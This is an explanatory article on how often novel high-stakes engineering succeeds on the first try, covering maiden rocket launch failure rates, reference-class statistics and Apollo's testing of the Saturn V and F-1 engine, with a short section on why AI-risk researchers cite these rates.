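# First-attempt success rates in spaceflight and other novel high-stakes engineering

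## What counts as a first attempt, and as a success

Engineers can test most machines in the conditions in which people will use them, and fix what breaks. A carmaker can drive a prototype on ordinary roads, repair it when something fails and drive it again. The builders of a space probe can test its parts on Earth, and often the whole probe, but its first flight through space is also the mission, and nobody can bring it back for repair. Rockets, crewed spacecraft and Moon landers share this difficulty to varying degrees, as do some machines that never leave the ground. Engineers have now made enough such attempts to compare how often they succeeded, but the results depend a good deal on what counts as a first attempt and as a success.

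A first attempt is the first use of a complete system in the conditions it was built for. Tests of separate parts do not count, nor do tests of the whole system in easier conditions. SpaceX had flown the upper stage of its Starship rocket several times at low altitude, mostly ending in a crash or an explosion, before it first launched the stage on top of its booster in April 2023, according to The Space Review's *Grading on a suborbital curve*. The April launch was Starship's first attempt by this definition, though this is debatable because SpaceX planned less than one full orbit.

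A system is irretrievable if nobody can recall, inspect or rebuild it once the attempt has begun. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that radio commands help only up to a point. He contrasts a car that an engineer can walk over to and fix with NASA's Viking 1 lander, which could receive new software from Earth. In November 1982, after the lander had worked on Mars for six years, controllers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which the lander needed to receive any further repairs, and NASA never regained contact.

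Whether there can be another try after a failure also depends on who bears the loss. When a rocket explodes, its builder can usually make another. Yudkowsky makes this distinction about Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost contact with three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Managers and scientists who had staked part of their careers on the probe had one try, but humanity could send others.

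### The gap between test and use

The gap between test and use is the difference between the conditions in which engineers tested a system and those in which it must work. Aerospace engineers try to narrow this gap before a first attempt by following the maxim "test like you fly". Gill, Gurecki and colleagues, writing for NASA, explain that the more closely ground tests replicate flight, the lower the risk of surprises during the mission. They add that many factors limit how far any programme can follow the maxim.

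The physical limits on what engineers can test before flight differ from one step of a mission to the next. In *"Test Like You Fly" Philosophy Applied to Ground Segment Testing*, prepared for the Aerospace Corporation, White (2008) identified which features of each step engineers can reproduce beforehand. For a satellite's ascent, she marked the environment as reproducible but the hardware configuration as not. For the later step in which the satellite finds the Sun, she marked the environment as not reproducible. A test can therefore reproduce most features of a step and still miss the one that causes a failure.

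Starship's launch pad is a simple example. The concrete under the rocket survived a ground test in February 2023 but broke up at the April launch. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, explained that the engines had run at only half their rated power in the test. Mars Observer is a harder case. As Yudkowsky recounts, the best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months without gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. SpaceX could in principle have run its engines at higher power on the ground, but NASA had no way to reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on Earth.

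### New builders, new designs and new tasks

Attempts called "first" vary widely in how much is new. Sometimes only the builder is new. A new entrant is a company or national space agency attempting something it has not done before, though others may have. Rocket Lab was one when it launched its first rocket from New Zealand. Sometimes an experienced builder flies a new design for a familiar task, as United Launch Alliance did with its Vulcan rocket. Executives told The Space Review before the launch that the BE-4 engine was the only hardware aboard that had never flown. Sometimes nobody has done the task before, as with the first crewed Moon landing.

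The distinction matters because builders have different experience to draw on with each kind of novelty. A new entrant can hire people who have done the work elsewhere and study published failures. An experienced builder with a new design has its own staff and procedures. For a new task, nobody has the relevant flight experience, so builders must rely on theory, ground tests and missions that only partly resemble the task.

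Many attempts combine several kinds of novelty. When SpaceX's Falcon 1 failed on its first orbital flight, some observers compared it unfavourably with the Atlas B of the 1950s, which had succeeded on its first. A writer in The Space Review objected that the Atlas B improved on an existing rocket, whereas Falcon 1 came from a new company with all-new equipment. Japan was a new entrant when its small SLIM lander made the country's first soft landing on the Moon in January 2024. Its engineers were also attempting something new for an uncrewed lander, a touchdown within 100 metres of a chosen point, when the usual precision was several kilometres to tens of kilometres.

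Deciding whether a modified machine is new also takes judgement. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, has to decide this for rockets because it wants different evidence for those with fewer than two flights. Its draft guidance, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, treats Falcon 1 and the first two versions of Falcon 9 as significantly different vehicles. The FAA considers a changed joint or a refined guidance algorithm too minor to make earlier flights irrelevant. A rocket assembled from stages that have all flown before, but never together, counts as new, and the FAA would give its builder's earlier flights less weight, or none.

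### Where to set the bar for success

Successes are hard to count because people define success differently. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who keeps a catalogue of space launches, calls a plain pass or fail "rather a blunt instrument" in *Launch Success Fractions*. He notes that standards have also changed. In the 1950s the US government might describe a launch that rose a few metres as a partial success, because the engines had lit and the rocket had gone in roughly the right direction. Today a commercial launch counts as a total failure if it does not deliver every customer's satellite to the right orbit in working order.

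McDowell's remedy is to score each launch between 0 and 1. For a launch with a single payload, he gives 1.00 for full success, 0.75 for an orbit that is usable but not the planned one, 0.40 for an unusable orbit, 0.25 if the payload never separates or the rocket fatally damages it, and 0.00 if the rocket does not reach orbit. When he needs a simple verdict, he counts anything below 0.75 as a failure. He admits that some subjectivity remains and that one could argue for a slightly lower threshold. The scale is useful because it separates a rocket that nearly worked from one that never got past its first stage.

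The definition of success can change how a first flight is recorded. On its debut in July 2024, the European launcher Ariane 6 delivered nine of its eleven payloads to the correct orbits, then could not restart its upper-stage engine for a third burn. Slingshot's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* lists the flight as a partial failure, but it would count as a success if the only criterion were reaching orbit.

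Test flights are harder to score, because their purpose is partly to find faults. Starship's first full launch ended in an explosion about four minutes into a planned 90-minute flight, and SpaceX staff cheered. Four days earlier, Musk had said that the flight would probably not succeed "if by success one means reaching orbit", but that any information which improved the next vehicles would make it a success. He deserves some credit for setting this standard in advance, though almost any launch would meet it. Virgin Orbit's LauncherOne ended its first flight in the Pacific, and FlightGlobal reported that the company presented it as a partial success. When Rocket Lab's first rocket failed to reach orbit, the NZ Herald called the launch a success, and the company's chief executive, Peter Beck, said that the point of a test flight was to learn what to fix. A table of whether rockets reached orbit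 on their first flight would count all three as failures. Both the builders' descriptions and the table's can be accurate, but a comparison between rockets needs to use the same standard for all of them.

The Japanese space agency, JAXA, published its success criteria for SLIM beforehand, as SpacePolicyOnline's *Japan’s SLIM Lunar Lander Notches More Successes* reported. Roughly, minimum success meant landing a small, light spacecraft with image-based navigation; full success meant landing within 100 metres of the target with the spacecraft still functioning; and extra success meant working on the surface until sunset. One of the two main engines lost its nozzle about 50 metres up, and the lander came to rest on its side, about 55 metres from the target. It lost power temporarily but resumed work when the Sun had moved, and it survived three lunar nights, which JAXA had not designed it to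 do. In *Smart Lander for Investigating Moon (SLIM) Project review press briefing*, the project manager, Sakai (2024), claimed success at all three levels. He was right by the published criteria, but a judge who required an upright landing with power from the start would have to count the mission as a failure.

Success also depends on which part of a mission is scored. Vulcan's first flight, in January 2024, launched Peregrine, a Moon lander built by the American company Astrobotic. The rocket worked, but Sakai's comparison of recent landers lists Peregrine as a failure. The FAA is concerned with public safety, so it scores a rocket's flight separately from the success of its mission. A rocket can fly exactly as planned with a dead satellite aboard, and one that completes its mission but drops debris outside the planned area would count as a failure. Under the FAA's guidance, if an earlier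 failure prevents a phase of flight from starting, that phase gets no score, so it counts as neither an attempt nor a failure. A lander lost on the way to the Moon would then be a failed mission but not a failed landing.

### Reference classes and base rates

A base rate is the share of past cases in which something happened, and it is a natural starting point for judging the next case. The past cases used to calculate it are called the reference class. JAXA's *Landing on the Moon* put the success rate of Moon landings since 2000 at about 50% before SLIM made its attempt. The reference class for that base rate is every lander since 2000, from any country. It could as well have been first landings by new entrants, landers built by national agencies or very light spacecraft, and each of these could have given a different rate.

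Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) explains that one event can be classified in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification. He argues that the problem affects versions of the main rivals to theories that define probability as a frequency, although many had thought it affected only the frequency theories.

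For a rocket with little or no flight history, the FAA asks operators to use the record of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances", and to judge similarity by the vehicle's characteristics, the builder's approach to reliability and the way the organisation works. A worked example in the guidance shows how much the failure rate can depend on which flights are grouped together. Of 67 flights that were the first or second of a new rocket from a new operator, 19 failed (28%). The FAA then splits the flights according to whether the operator had ever built a rocket before and whether the engine was brand new. The overall 28% is a poor guide to any of the three resulting groups, in which 10 of 14 flights (71%), 4 of 27 (15%) and 5 of 26 (19%) failed. The agency concludes that the group with the 71% rate is distinct and that the other two overlap too much to be treated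 as separate categories.

Splitting a class makes its members more alike but leaves fewer of them, which makes the estimated success rate less certain. The FAA's example uses a standard method that adds half a success and half a failure to the observed counts, then calculates a range of plausible underlying rates. If seven of ten first attempts succeeded, the observed rate is 70%, but the 95% range for the true rate is roughly 39% to 91%. Ten cases are therefore hardly enough to distinguish a task at which builders usually fail from one at which they nearly always succeed. With 28 successes in 40 attempts, the observed rate is the same and the range is still about 55% to 82%. These ranges account only for chance. They assume that the cases belong together and that the next attempt resembles them, and the calculation does not test either assumption.

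### Why people who study AI risk ask about these rates

Some researchers believe that humanity will face a "first critical try" with artificial intelligence, meaning the first attempt at which failure would be both catastrophic and impossible to recover from. Their concern is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when they cannot check it. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers can safely test alignment only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that the result must then hold for AI that could. They suggest that anyone who finds this demand unscientific should talk to the designers of space probes. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) points out that people do sometimes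 get complex technical things right the first time, such as the Moon landing. He writes that they generally do so by learning enough from similar work at lower stakes, and he treats whether AI developers will be able to do the same as a separate question.

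## How often new rockets fail on their first flight

Nearly half of the new rockets that have tried to reach orbit since 2010 failed on their first flight. Slingshot, which owns the launch database Seradata, tabulated these flights in *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* after the German company Isar Aerospace lost its Spectrum rocket about half a minute into its debut in March 2025. Of 40 first flights, 18 had failed (45%). With so few flights, the 95% range for the underlying rate is roughly 30% to 60%.

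Rockets in general fail far less often. McDowell's *Satellite statistics*, on Jonathan's Space Pages, lists 403 failures to reach orbit in 7,390 attempts by late September 2026, or about 5.5%. Seradata appears to also count some launches that reached orbit and went wrong afterwards, which makes the comparison a little unfair to new rockets but cannot explain so large a gap.

Seradata published a similar table twelve years earlier, in *Analysis and Data* (2013), for rockets that debuted from 1990 onwards. Four rockets appear in both tables.

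| Flight | Failures, debuts 1990–2013 | Failures, debuts 2010–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11 of 22 (50%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Second | 6 of 20 (30%) | 7 of 26 (27%) |
| Third | 2 of 15 (13%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |
| Fourth | 2 of 13 (15%) | 2 of 13 (15%) |
| Fifth | 1 of 12 (8%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |

In 2013 Seradata thought that debuts were becoming more reliable, because only three of the ten since 2000 had failed. Ten cases were too few to show this, and the later table does not support it either. Four of the rockets in that table also appear in the earlier one, and all four succeeded on their first flight. Of the other 35, 18 failed.

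### Errors and judgement calls in the table

The 2025 table has several mistakes. It has 39 rows but gives the total as 40, and it dates Spectrum's launch to January instead of March. It lists two failures for Japan's tiny SS-520, but the rocket's second attempt to reach orbit, in February 2018, succeeded. The entries for China's Long March 5 stop at its failed second flight, though it has flown several times since. Some rockets are missing, including Starship and China's Ceres-1 and Kinetica-1.

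Whether Ariane 6's debut in July 2024 counts as a failure is a matter of judgement. Slingshot scores it as one without giving a reason, presumably because of the failed engine restart. The table allows only "OK" or "FAIL", and neither fits such a flight well. Ariane 6 has since flown nine more times without a failure. Scoring its debut as a success and using the 39 actual rows gives 17 failures, or 44%. None of these corrections changes the first-flight rate by more than a couple of percentage points, which is small compared with the uncertainty from chance.

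The corrections matter more for second flights, where the numbers are smaller. In the table, 2 of the 13 rockets that succeeded on their first flight failed on their second, as did 5 of the 13 that failed on their first. The SS-520 correction reduces the five to four, and the difference between two failures and four could easily be luck.

Adding the 2013 table and counting each rocket once strengthens the pattern. Second flights then failed in 3 of 20 cases (15%) after a successful first flight and in 9 of 23 (39%) after a failed one. If the first result had no bearing on the second, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in ten. A failed first flight is probably a bad sign for the next one, but not a very strong one, since most builders who failed and tried again succeeded on the second attempt.

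### Rockets that drop out

The failure rate in the table falls quickly with each flight, partly because engineers fix the defects that earlier flights reveal, a process called reliability growth. The rate also falls because the worst rockets drop out of the data when their builders run out of money or give up after a failure.

Five of the 18 rockets that failed on their debut have no second flight in the table. Spectrum had only just flown, but other builders had given up. According to *Small Launchers*, an industry survey (Kulu, 2025), Relativity Space raised over $1.3 billion and cancelled Terran 1 after one flight. ABL Space failed on its only launch in 2023, lost its second rocket in testing, and turned to missiles. That second rocket does not count as a failed flight in any launch table, because it never left the ground.

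Seradata's summary figure covers only the 12 rockets with all five flights on record, which had 7 failures in 60 flights, or 12%. Across every flight in the table's five columns, including those of rockets that stopped early, there were 28 failures in 109 flights, or 26%. An investor or satellite owner choosing a brand-new rocket faces a risk closer to the second figure, because nobody knows in advance which rockets will reach a fifth flight.

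Long gaps between flights also distort the later columns. Japan's KAIROS failed on both of its flights in 2024, but its third flight is missing from the table because it didn't fly again until 2026, when it also failed.

None of the 12 rockets failed on its fifth flight, but with so few flights, the true failure rate could still be nearly one in five. At least seven of the 12 have failed on later flights: Falcon 9, Rocket Lab's Electron, Virgin Orbit's LauncherOne, Europe's Vega, Japan's Epsilon and H3, and Alpha, from the Texas company Firefly. Alpha's seventh flight, in March 2026, was only its third full success, according to Dinner (2026), in *Firefly Aerospace's Alpha rocket reaches orbit on 1st launch since explosive accidents*.

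### An argument about which rockets are new

The crash of SpaceX's first Falcon 1 in March 2006 started a short dispute in The Space Review about how to count debuts. Day (2006), in *Our rockets always blow up*, found from McDowell's launch lists that fewer than half of new rockets had failed on their first orbital attempt, although many people had said the crash was to be expected because most new rockets fail. He counted only the first attempt of each family of rockets since Sputnik, so he included the American Thor Able but not its relatives Thor Agena and Delta. There were 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures, a failure rate of 44%, or 48% if the partial successes count as failures.

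A week later, Hill (2006) replied in *First flight success isn’t the whole story* that many of the successes were not really first attempts. He classed nine of Day's 25 as descendants of missiles or earlier rockets whose builders had already learned a good deal from failures. One was the Atlas B, whose predecessor, the Atlas A missile, had needed three tries to fly successfully.

Hill makes a good point, but his evidence is one-sided because he looked for rockets based on earlier designs only among the successes. Thor Able failed on its debut even though its first stage was a missile that had already flown. Hill also didn't mark some successful rockets that were converted missiles, such as Russia's Rockot and Shtil. To show that building on an earlier design helps, he would have needed to mark derived rockets in both lists and compare their failure rate with that of wholly new rockets.

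A second reply, The Space Review's *First flight facts* (2006), objected to including the earliest rockets, since almost nobody knew how to build one then. It covered only launches between January 1980 and March 2002 and left out rockets derived directly from existing ones. Of the 29 first flights, 14 failed (48%), about eight times the failure rate for all launches in the period.

Excluding the early years makes little difference. Day's list has 12 failures in 26 debuts before 1980 and 9 in 22 from 1980 onwards. Counts that cover different periods and define "new" differently all give failure rates between about 40% and 50%. This stability is surprising, given how much rocket engineering has improved. Inexperienced builders may have kept entering the field, offsetting the improvement.

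### New and experienced builders

The failure rate on first flights varies most with the builder's experience. In The Space Review's count, experienced companies failed on 33% of their debuts and novices on 73%, which fits 6 failures in 18 and 8 in 11. Experienced companies did no better on their second flights, failing on 38%, while the novices' failure rate fell only to 57%. The Space Review concluded that a novice was almost certain to have a failure in its first two launches. That slightly overstates the risk, which is about 88% if the flights are independent.

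Dividing Seradata's 2025 table the same way shows that 11 of 15 new builders failed on their debut (73%), against 7 of 24 experienced ones (29%). A builder counts as experienced here if an earlier rocket of its own, or of its national programme, had already put a satellite into orbit. Chance would produce a gap at least this wide only about one time in a hundred. Both rates are close to those from 1980 to 2002, although the rockets are entirely different.

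Some of the assignments are debatable. South Korea's KSLV-II counts as an experienced builder's rocket because the country's earlier KSLV-I had reached orbit on its third attempt. The Chinese company LandSpace counts as a new builder for its second rocket, Zhuque-2, because its first rocket had failed. Reclassifying either one changes the rates by only a few percentage points.

A rocket's size may also affect its reliability. The Aerospace Corporation (2019), which estimates the odds of success for American military and intelligence launches, found that medium-sized rockets had been more reliable than small or heavy ones across more than 800 American and European missions. It therefore makes separate predictions for each class. Seven of 11 small launchers succeeded on their first flight.

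It is hard to tell how much of this is due to size, because new companies usually start with small rockets, while the medium rockets that the corporation names (Atlas V, Delta IV and Falcon 9) had long records and experienced builders. There are exceptions, but too few to separate the effect of size from that of experience. India's SSLV and Japan's SS-520 were small rockets from experienced space agencies, and both failed on their debuts. New Glenn, a heavy rocket and the first orbital one from Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin, reached orbit on its first attempt.

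### Debuts since Spectrum

Twelve more new rockets made their first attempt to reach orbit between Spectrum's crash and the end of November 2026. "Experienced" means the same in this table as above.

| Rocket | Builder | First flight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eris | Gilmour Space, Australia (new) | July 2025 | Failure |
| Zhuque-3 | LandSpace, China (experienced) | December 2025 | Success |
| Long March 12A | Chinese state (experienced) | December 2025 | Success |
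| Hanbit-Nano | Innospace, South Korea (new) | December 2025 | Failure |
| Ceres-2 | Galactic Energy, China (experienced) | January 2026 | Failure |
| Kinetica 2 | CAS Space, China (experienced) | March 2026 | Success |
| Tianlong-3 | Space Pioneer, China (experienced) | April 2026 | Failure |
| Soyuz-5 | Progress, Russia (experienced) | April 2026 | Success |
| Long March 12B | Chinese state (experienced) | June 2026 | Success |
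| Long March 10B | Chinese state (experienced) | July 2026 | Success |
| Vikram-1 | Skyroot Aerospace, India (new) | July 2026 | Success |
| Pallas-1 | Galactic Energy, China (experienced) | September 2026 | Success |

The list leaves out new versions of rockets that had already flown, such as the four-booster Ariane 64, and an Iranian launch that may not have been aimed at orbit. It also leaves out Starship because its first full flight was in 2023, though SpaceX did not send it into orbit until its 14th test flight, in September 2026 (CBS News, *SpaceX launches Starship on giant rocket's first flight to orbit*, 2026).

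Four of the 12 failed, a lower rate than the earlier 45%, mostly because nine of the 12 came from experienced builders. If each group had failed at its earlier rate, there would have been about five failures. Several Chinese companies that were newcomers a few years ago are now on their second or third rocket. Adding the 12 to the 39 debuts listed by Seradata gives 22 failures in 51 debuts (43%). New builders failed in 13 of 18 debuts, and experienced builders in 9 of 33.

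Two of the new rockets' failures were clear. Eris slid sideways off its pad and fell back after 14 seconds, and Hanbit-Nano crashed after about a minute (Wall, 2025, *12 times rockets and spacecraft crashed and burned in 2025*). Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A reached orbit but lost the first stages that their builders had hoped to land. Wall argues that it is not entirely fair to call these flights failures, since landing the booster was a secondary goal. If success required both reaching orbit and landing the booster, there would be at least six failures in 12.

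Isar's chief executive, Daniel Metzler, called Spectrum's 30-second first flight "a great success", but Slingshot found this unconvincing. The rocket reached orbit from Norway on its second flight in September 2026, as Wall (2026) reported in *Private German rocket makes history, reaches orbit from European soil*.

Neutron, Rocket Lab's larger rocket, will test a builder with a long record on a much smaller one. Its debut has slipped repeatedly, and by August 2026 the chance of a launch that year was shrinking, according to Spaceflight Now's *Window for 2026 launch debut of Rocket Lab’s Neutron rocket ‘is narrowing’* (2026). Peter Beck has set a clear standard for the first flight, and Kulu quotes him as promising that nobody will hear "some rubbish about clearing the pad being a success".

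### Failures after a good debut

A successful first flight is weak evidence that a rocket is reliable. A rocket that fails one launch in five has an 80% chance of succeeding on its first flight and a 41% chance of succeeding on all of its first four. In Seradata's two tables, Falcon 9, Long March 5, Vega-C, Pegasus and Japan's M-V all succeeded on their first flight but failed at least once by their fifth. Of the eight orbital launches that failed in 2026 up to late November, five were within the first five flights of a new rocket.

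One of the five was Vulcan, from United Launch Alliance (ULA). Its debut in January 2024 went well, but its fifth flight, on 15 November 2026, failed to reach orbit with 40 internet satellites for Amazon aboard. It was the first mission ULA had lost outright since Boeing and Lockheed Martin formed the company in 2006. CBS News reported in *United Launch Alliance loses Vulcan rocket and 40 Amazon Leo internet satellites* that the first stage seemed to burn for longer than planned and to separate late.

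There had been warnings on Vulcan's second flight, when a nozzle on one of its solid-fuel side boosters failed, and on its fourth, when something similar happened. Vulcan still delivered its payloads both times, so Seradata's table lists the second flight as "OK". The fourth flight led to nine months of investigation and redesign, and the US Space Force suspended its own Vulcan launches.

The November loss seems to have had a different cause, though the findings are preliminary. Wall (2026) reported in *ULA lost a Vulcan Centaur rocket 10 minutes after launch* that ULA's early data pointed to low booster performance just after liftoff. According to BGR's *Amazon Lost 40 Leo Satellites During This Failed Rocket Launch* (2026), the solid boosters worked and the problem was apparently the fuel supply to the two main engines.

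Vulcan also shows how the definition of a new rocket can change the number of failed debuts. November's failed launch was the first of a version with six solid boosters and a longer nose cone. It was the Vulcan family's fifth flight, so it counts as a failed debut only if each version is treated as a new rocket. Amazon called the mission "inaugural", meaning its own first launch on Vulcan.

New Glenn's record worsened faster. It reached orbit on its debut in January 2025 and again that November, when Blue Origin also landed the first stage. Its third flight, in 2026, failed. On 28 May the next rocket exploded during a static firing, a test in which engineers run the engines while clamps hold the rocket to the pad. Nobody was hurt and the rocket carried no satellites, but the explosion badly damaged New Glenn's only launch pad. BGR's *After Blue Origin's Huge Explosion* (2026) reported that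 the company hoped to fly again within the year. By late November the company had postponed the flight until January 2027, according to Mediasat's *Ariane 6 Launches 36 More Amazon Leo Internet Satellites* (2026).

Blue Origin traced the explosion to an oxygen valve in one of the first stage's seven BE-4 engines. Vulcan uses the same engine, and Blue Origin had fitted a fix to the pair of engines that flew in November. By then, BE-4 engines had powered two successful debuts and several later flights without this fault destroying a rocket. The explosion will not appear in launch statistics because the rocket was still on the ground.

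## How Apollo tested the Saturn V and the lunar module

The Saturn V, the rocket that sent American astronauts to the Moon, reached orbit on its first flight in November 1967 and on all 12 flights that followed. New rockets from experienced builders usually succeed on their first flight, but the Saturn V was far larger than anything its builders had flown before. None of the ten launches of its smaller predecessor, the Saturn I, failed. William Lucas, a director of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, recalls in his foreword to Bilstein's history *Stages to Saturn* (1980) that NASA officials had expected half of them to fail.

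The Saturn V had three stages. Five F-1 engines burning kerosene and liquid oxygen powered the first stage, and five J-2 engines burning liquid hydrogen powered the second. The third stage had a single J-2, which had to restart in orbit to send the spacecraft towards the Moon. This stage had already flown on another rocket, the Saturn IB, but the two lower stages were new.

### Testing parts, engines and stages

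Rocketdyne, which built the F-1 engine, first tested parts such as the turbopump separately, and pushed some of them beyond their normal limits to see how much margin they had. It then had to qualify the engine by showing that the design could withstand more than a flight would demand. According to *F-1 Saturn V First Stage Engine*, by the Rocketdyne engineer Biggs (2023), the company took two engines from the production line and ran each through 20 starts and 2,250 seconds of firing, while a flight needed one start and about 165 seconds.

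Rocketdyne also ran a reliability demonstration in which it declared before each firing that the result would count, so nobody could later dismiss a failure as an experiment. The engine completed the equivalent of 336 tests without failing. If the tests were independent, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.9% per engine, or about a 4% chance that at least one engine fails on a five-engine flight.

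To catch manufacturing defects, Rocketdyne fired every F-1 engine twice before delivery, for 40 seconds and then for 165. Engineers then fired each complete first stage on the ground for 125 seconds, which according to Biggs was the longest run possible without the acceleration of flight. Bilstein writes that an F-1 had fired for an average of 650 seconds before launch, about four times the length of its flight. The Soviet Union, by contrast, never fired the complete first stage of its N1 Moon rocket on the ground before launching it.

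### Combustion instability in the F-1

The F-1's most serious problem on the test stand was combustion instability. A metal plate called the injector sprayed fuel and oxygen into the combustion chamber through about 6,300 small holes. Uneven burning sent pressure waves through the chamber, and the waves disturbed the burning. When the waves and the burning reinforced each other, the waves grew. *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) explains that the waves usually match the chamber's natural acoustic frequencies, much as the pitch of an organ pipe depends on its length. Sonny Morea, who managed the F-1 programme, told NASA that an unstable engine could burn through its chamber in milliseconds.

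Combustion became unstable without any deliberate disturbance in 20 of the 44 tests of full-size injectors between January 1959 and May 1960. When Rocketdyne started testing complete engines, other faults kept them to two-thirds of their planned thrust for the first year. According to Biggs, instability occurred in about one in ten of those tests, but the engines survived. At full thrust in the second year, it occurred 11 times, causing damage every time and destroying three engines. The tests at reduced thrust had revealed the problem but little about how severe it would be at full thrust.

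In November 1962 Wernher von Braun, the director of Marshall, wrote that despite ten years of research, nobody understood the combustion process well enough to design an injector that would avoid instability. Engineers had to work almost entirely by trial and error, and a solution for one engine usually did not work for another. Two months later Brainerd Holmes, the head of NASA's crewed spaceflight office, asked whether it was time to start on a backup. Marshall and Rocketdyne persuaded him that a backup would only distract from the repair.

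The repair effort, Project First, ran from October 1962 to September 1966 and used about 2,000 of the F-1's roughly 3,200 full-scale tests. Engineers tried 14 spray patterns and 15 arrangements of baffles, which were metal walls that divided the injector's face into compartments. More than 90% of the tests used versions of one spray pattern with 13 compartments, which became the flight design.

Engineers tested injectors by setting off small bombs inside running engines to provoke instability. If they had waited for it to appear by itself, they would have needed about 3,000 firings without an incident to show with 95% confidence that it would occur in fewer than one firing in a thousand. Oefelein and Yang describe the standard bomb as a powder charge of 13.5 grains, a little under a gram, in a protective case mounted in the side of the chamber. It usually went off within a second of the engine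 reaching full power, and the initial jolt was about as large as the chamber's normal pressure. Engineers then measured how long the engine took to settle.

An injector passed if the oscillation died away fast enough. Biggs remembers the limit as 45 milliseconds, but Rocketdyne's progress report for late 1964 gives a maximum of 100, which also fits Bilstein's account. The report is probably more reliable because it was written at the time. In early tests, instability had lasted more than 1,600 milliseconds. The changes that worked look minor, such as wider fuel holes, different angles between the jets and a new arrangement of baffles. Marshall approved the injector for flight in January 1965.

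Engineers cured the F-1 engine's instability without fully explaining it. William Brennan, a Rocketdyne executive, said in 1967 that its causes were "still not completely understood". None of the 65 F-1 engines that flew became unstable. Trial and error could work because the engineers could reproduce the failure on the ground and test another engine if they lost one.

Engineers never fully explained a fault in the oxygen pump either. Broken vanes destroyed four engines, each about 110 seconds into a firing. Two investigations found no reason for the timing, and engineers put it down to coincidence. As an added safeguard, they limited the pump's impeller to 3,500 seconds of use, while no flight engine ran for more than 800 seconds. Even so, Biggs says, people who knew the engine's history waited anxiously on every launch until 110 seconds had passed.

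### Checking the assembled rocket

The tested stages still had many faults when they reached Kennedy Space Center. In March 1967 managers were dealing with about 1,200 problems on the first Saturn V, including a stray bolt in an F-1 engine. In June workers had to take the assembled rocket apart because the second stage had flawed welds. The countdown rehearsal then took three weeks instead of about one. Some valves opened together instead of in sequence, and moisture shorted cables in the third stage.

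Arthur Rudolph, the Saturn V programme manager, said he was not surprised, since nobody had put all these parts together before. He also complained that production parts often fell short of the standard shown in qualification tests.

On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in a ground test, in an Apollo command module on top of a Saturn IB, when fire broke out in the cabin. They could not escape, and all three died. They had been due to make the first crewed Apollo flight, later named Apollo 1, the following month.

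The rocket held no fuel, and NASA had not classed the test as hazardous. But the cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, about three times the pressure planned for orbit, so in that respect the rehearsal was more dangerous than the flight. The inner hatch also opened inwards. NASA afterwards fitted a hatch that opened quickly, replaced many flammable materials and changed the cabin atmosphere for ground tests. More than 20 months passed before an Apollo crew flew.

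### The decision to fly every stage at once

Until late 1963, NASA planned to test the Saturn V by adding one live stage at a time. The first launch would have carried dummy upper stages, and the second would have had a live second stage. Marshall had tested the Saturn I this way. If a launch failed, engineers would have a good idea where to look, because they had changed only one major thing.

George Mueller, who succeeded Holmes that September, decided that this approach could not put people on the Moon by the end of the decade. Mueller (1963), in *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, told NASA's centres to fly the complete rocket from its first launch, with every stage live and a spacecraft on top. This is called all-up testing. The US Air Force had already used it for missiles, and Mueller had worked on several of its missile programmes.

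Bilstein reckoned that the older practice would have taken four flights to do what the first Saturn V did in one: a launch of the first stage alone, one with two stages, one with three, and one with the spacecraft added. All-up testing saved three flights at this point. Mueller's schedule also moved the first crew from the seventh launch to the third, which saved four. The first Saturn V and its spacecraft cost about $180 million, so four more such flights would have cost about $720 million, although dummy stages would have made some cheaper.

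Von Braun's engineers were shocked, because they had launched dozens of V-2 missiles before that weapon was ready for use and remembered many failures of the later Redstone and Jupiter. In *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, von Braun recalled that experience had taught them not to make more than one major change between flights. They worried about the second stage's five hydrogen engines, and one asked how anybody could estimate the odds for a stage that had never flown. Mueller replied "So what?" when Rudolph showed him models of the Saturn V and the Air Force's much simpler Minuteman missile side by side.

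The engineers were right that a failure would be harder to diagnose and would destroy more expensive hardware, but a flight with dummy stages doesn't test the real ones. Von Braun agreed to the plan within days, though he wanted a fallback and still had some private doubts. Dieter Grau, who ran Marshall's quality laboratory, later wrote that neither Mueller nor his opponents could be certain whether the plan would succeed.

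### Apollo 4 and Apollo 6

The first Saturn V flew without a crew on 9 November 1967, as Apollo 4, and achieved what NASA had planned. All three stages worked. The third restarted after two orbits and put the spacecraft on a path that reached more than 16,000 kilometres from Earth, and the command module survived re-entry. Von Braun told Rudolph that he had not thought such a flawless first flight possible.

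The second, Apollo 6, launched on 4 April 1968 and went badly. About two minutes after launch, the rocket began to shake lengthwise five times a second, a problem known as pogo that had been milder on Apollo 4. A second-stage engine later lost thrust and shut down. The command to close its oxygen valve went to another engine by mistake, shutting that one down too. The rocket reached an elliptical orbit, where the third stage failed to restart.

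Apollo 6 was at best a partial success when measured against its own plan. Von Braun said that astronauts aboard would have returned safely but could not have gone to the Moon. Lucas counts no failures in 32 launches of the Saturn family, which is defensible if success means reaching orbit.

Engineers traced the engine trouble to a fuel line that fed the J-2's igniter. They tested the line at higher pressures, flow rates and vibration than they expected in flight, and it held. Then they put eight lines in a vacuum chamber and pumped liquid hydrogen through them, and all eight broke within 100 seconds. The earlier tests had hidden the weakness because they were done in air, which liquefied around the cold line's flexible sections and damped the vibration. The lines had no such protection in space. Rocketdyne replaced the flexible sections with bends in the pipe.

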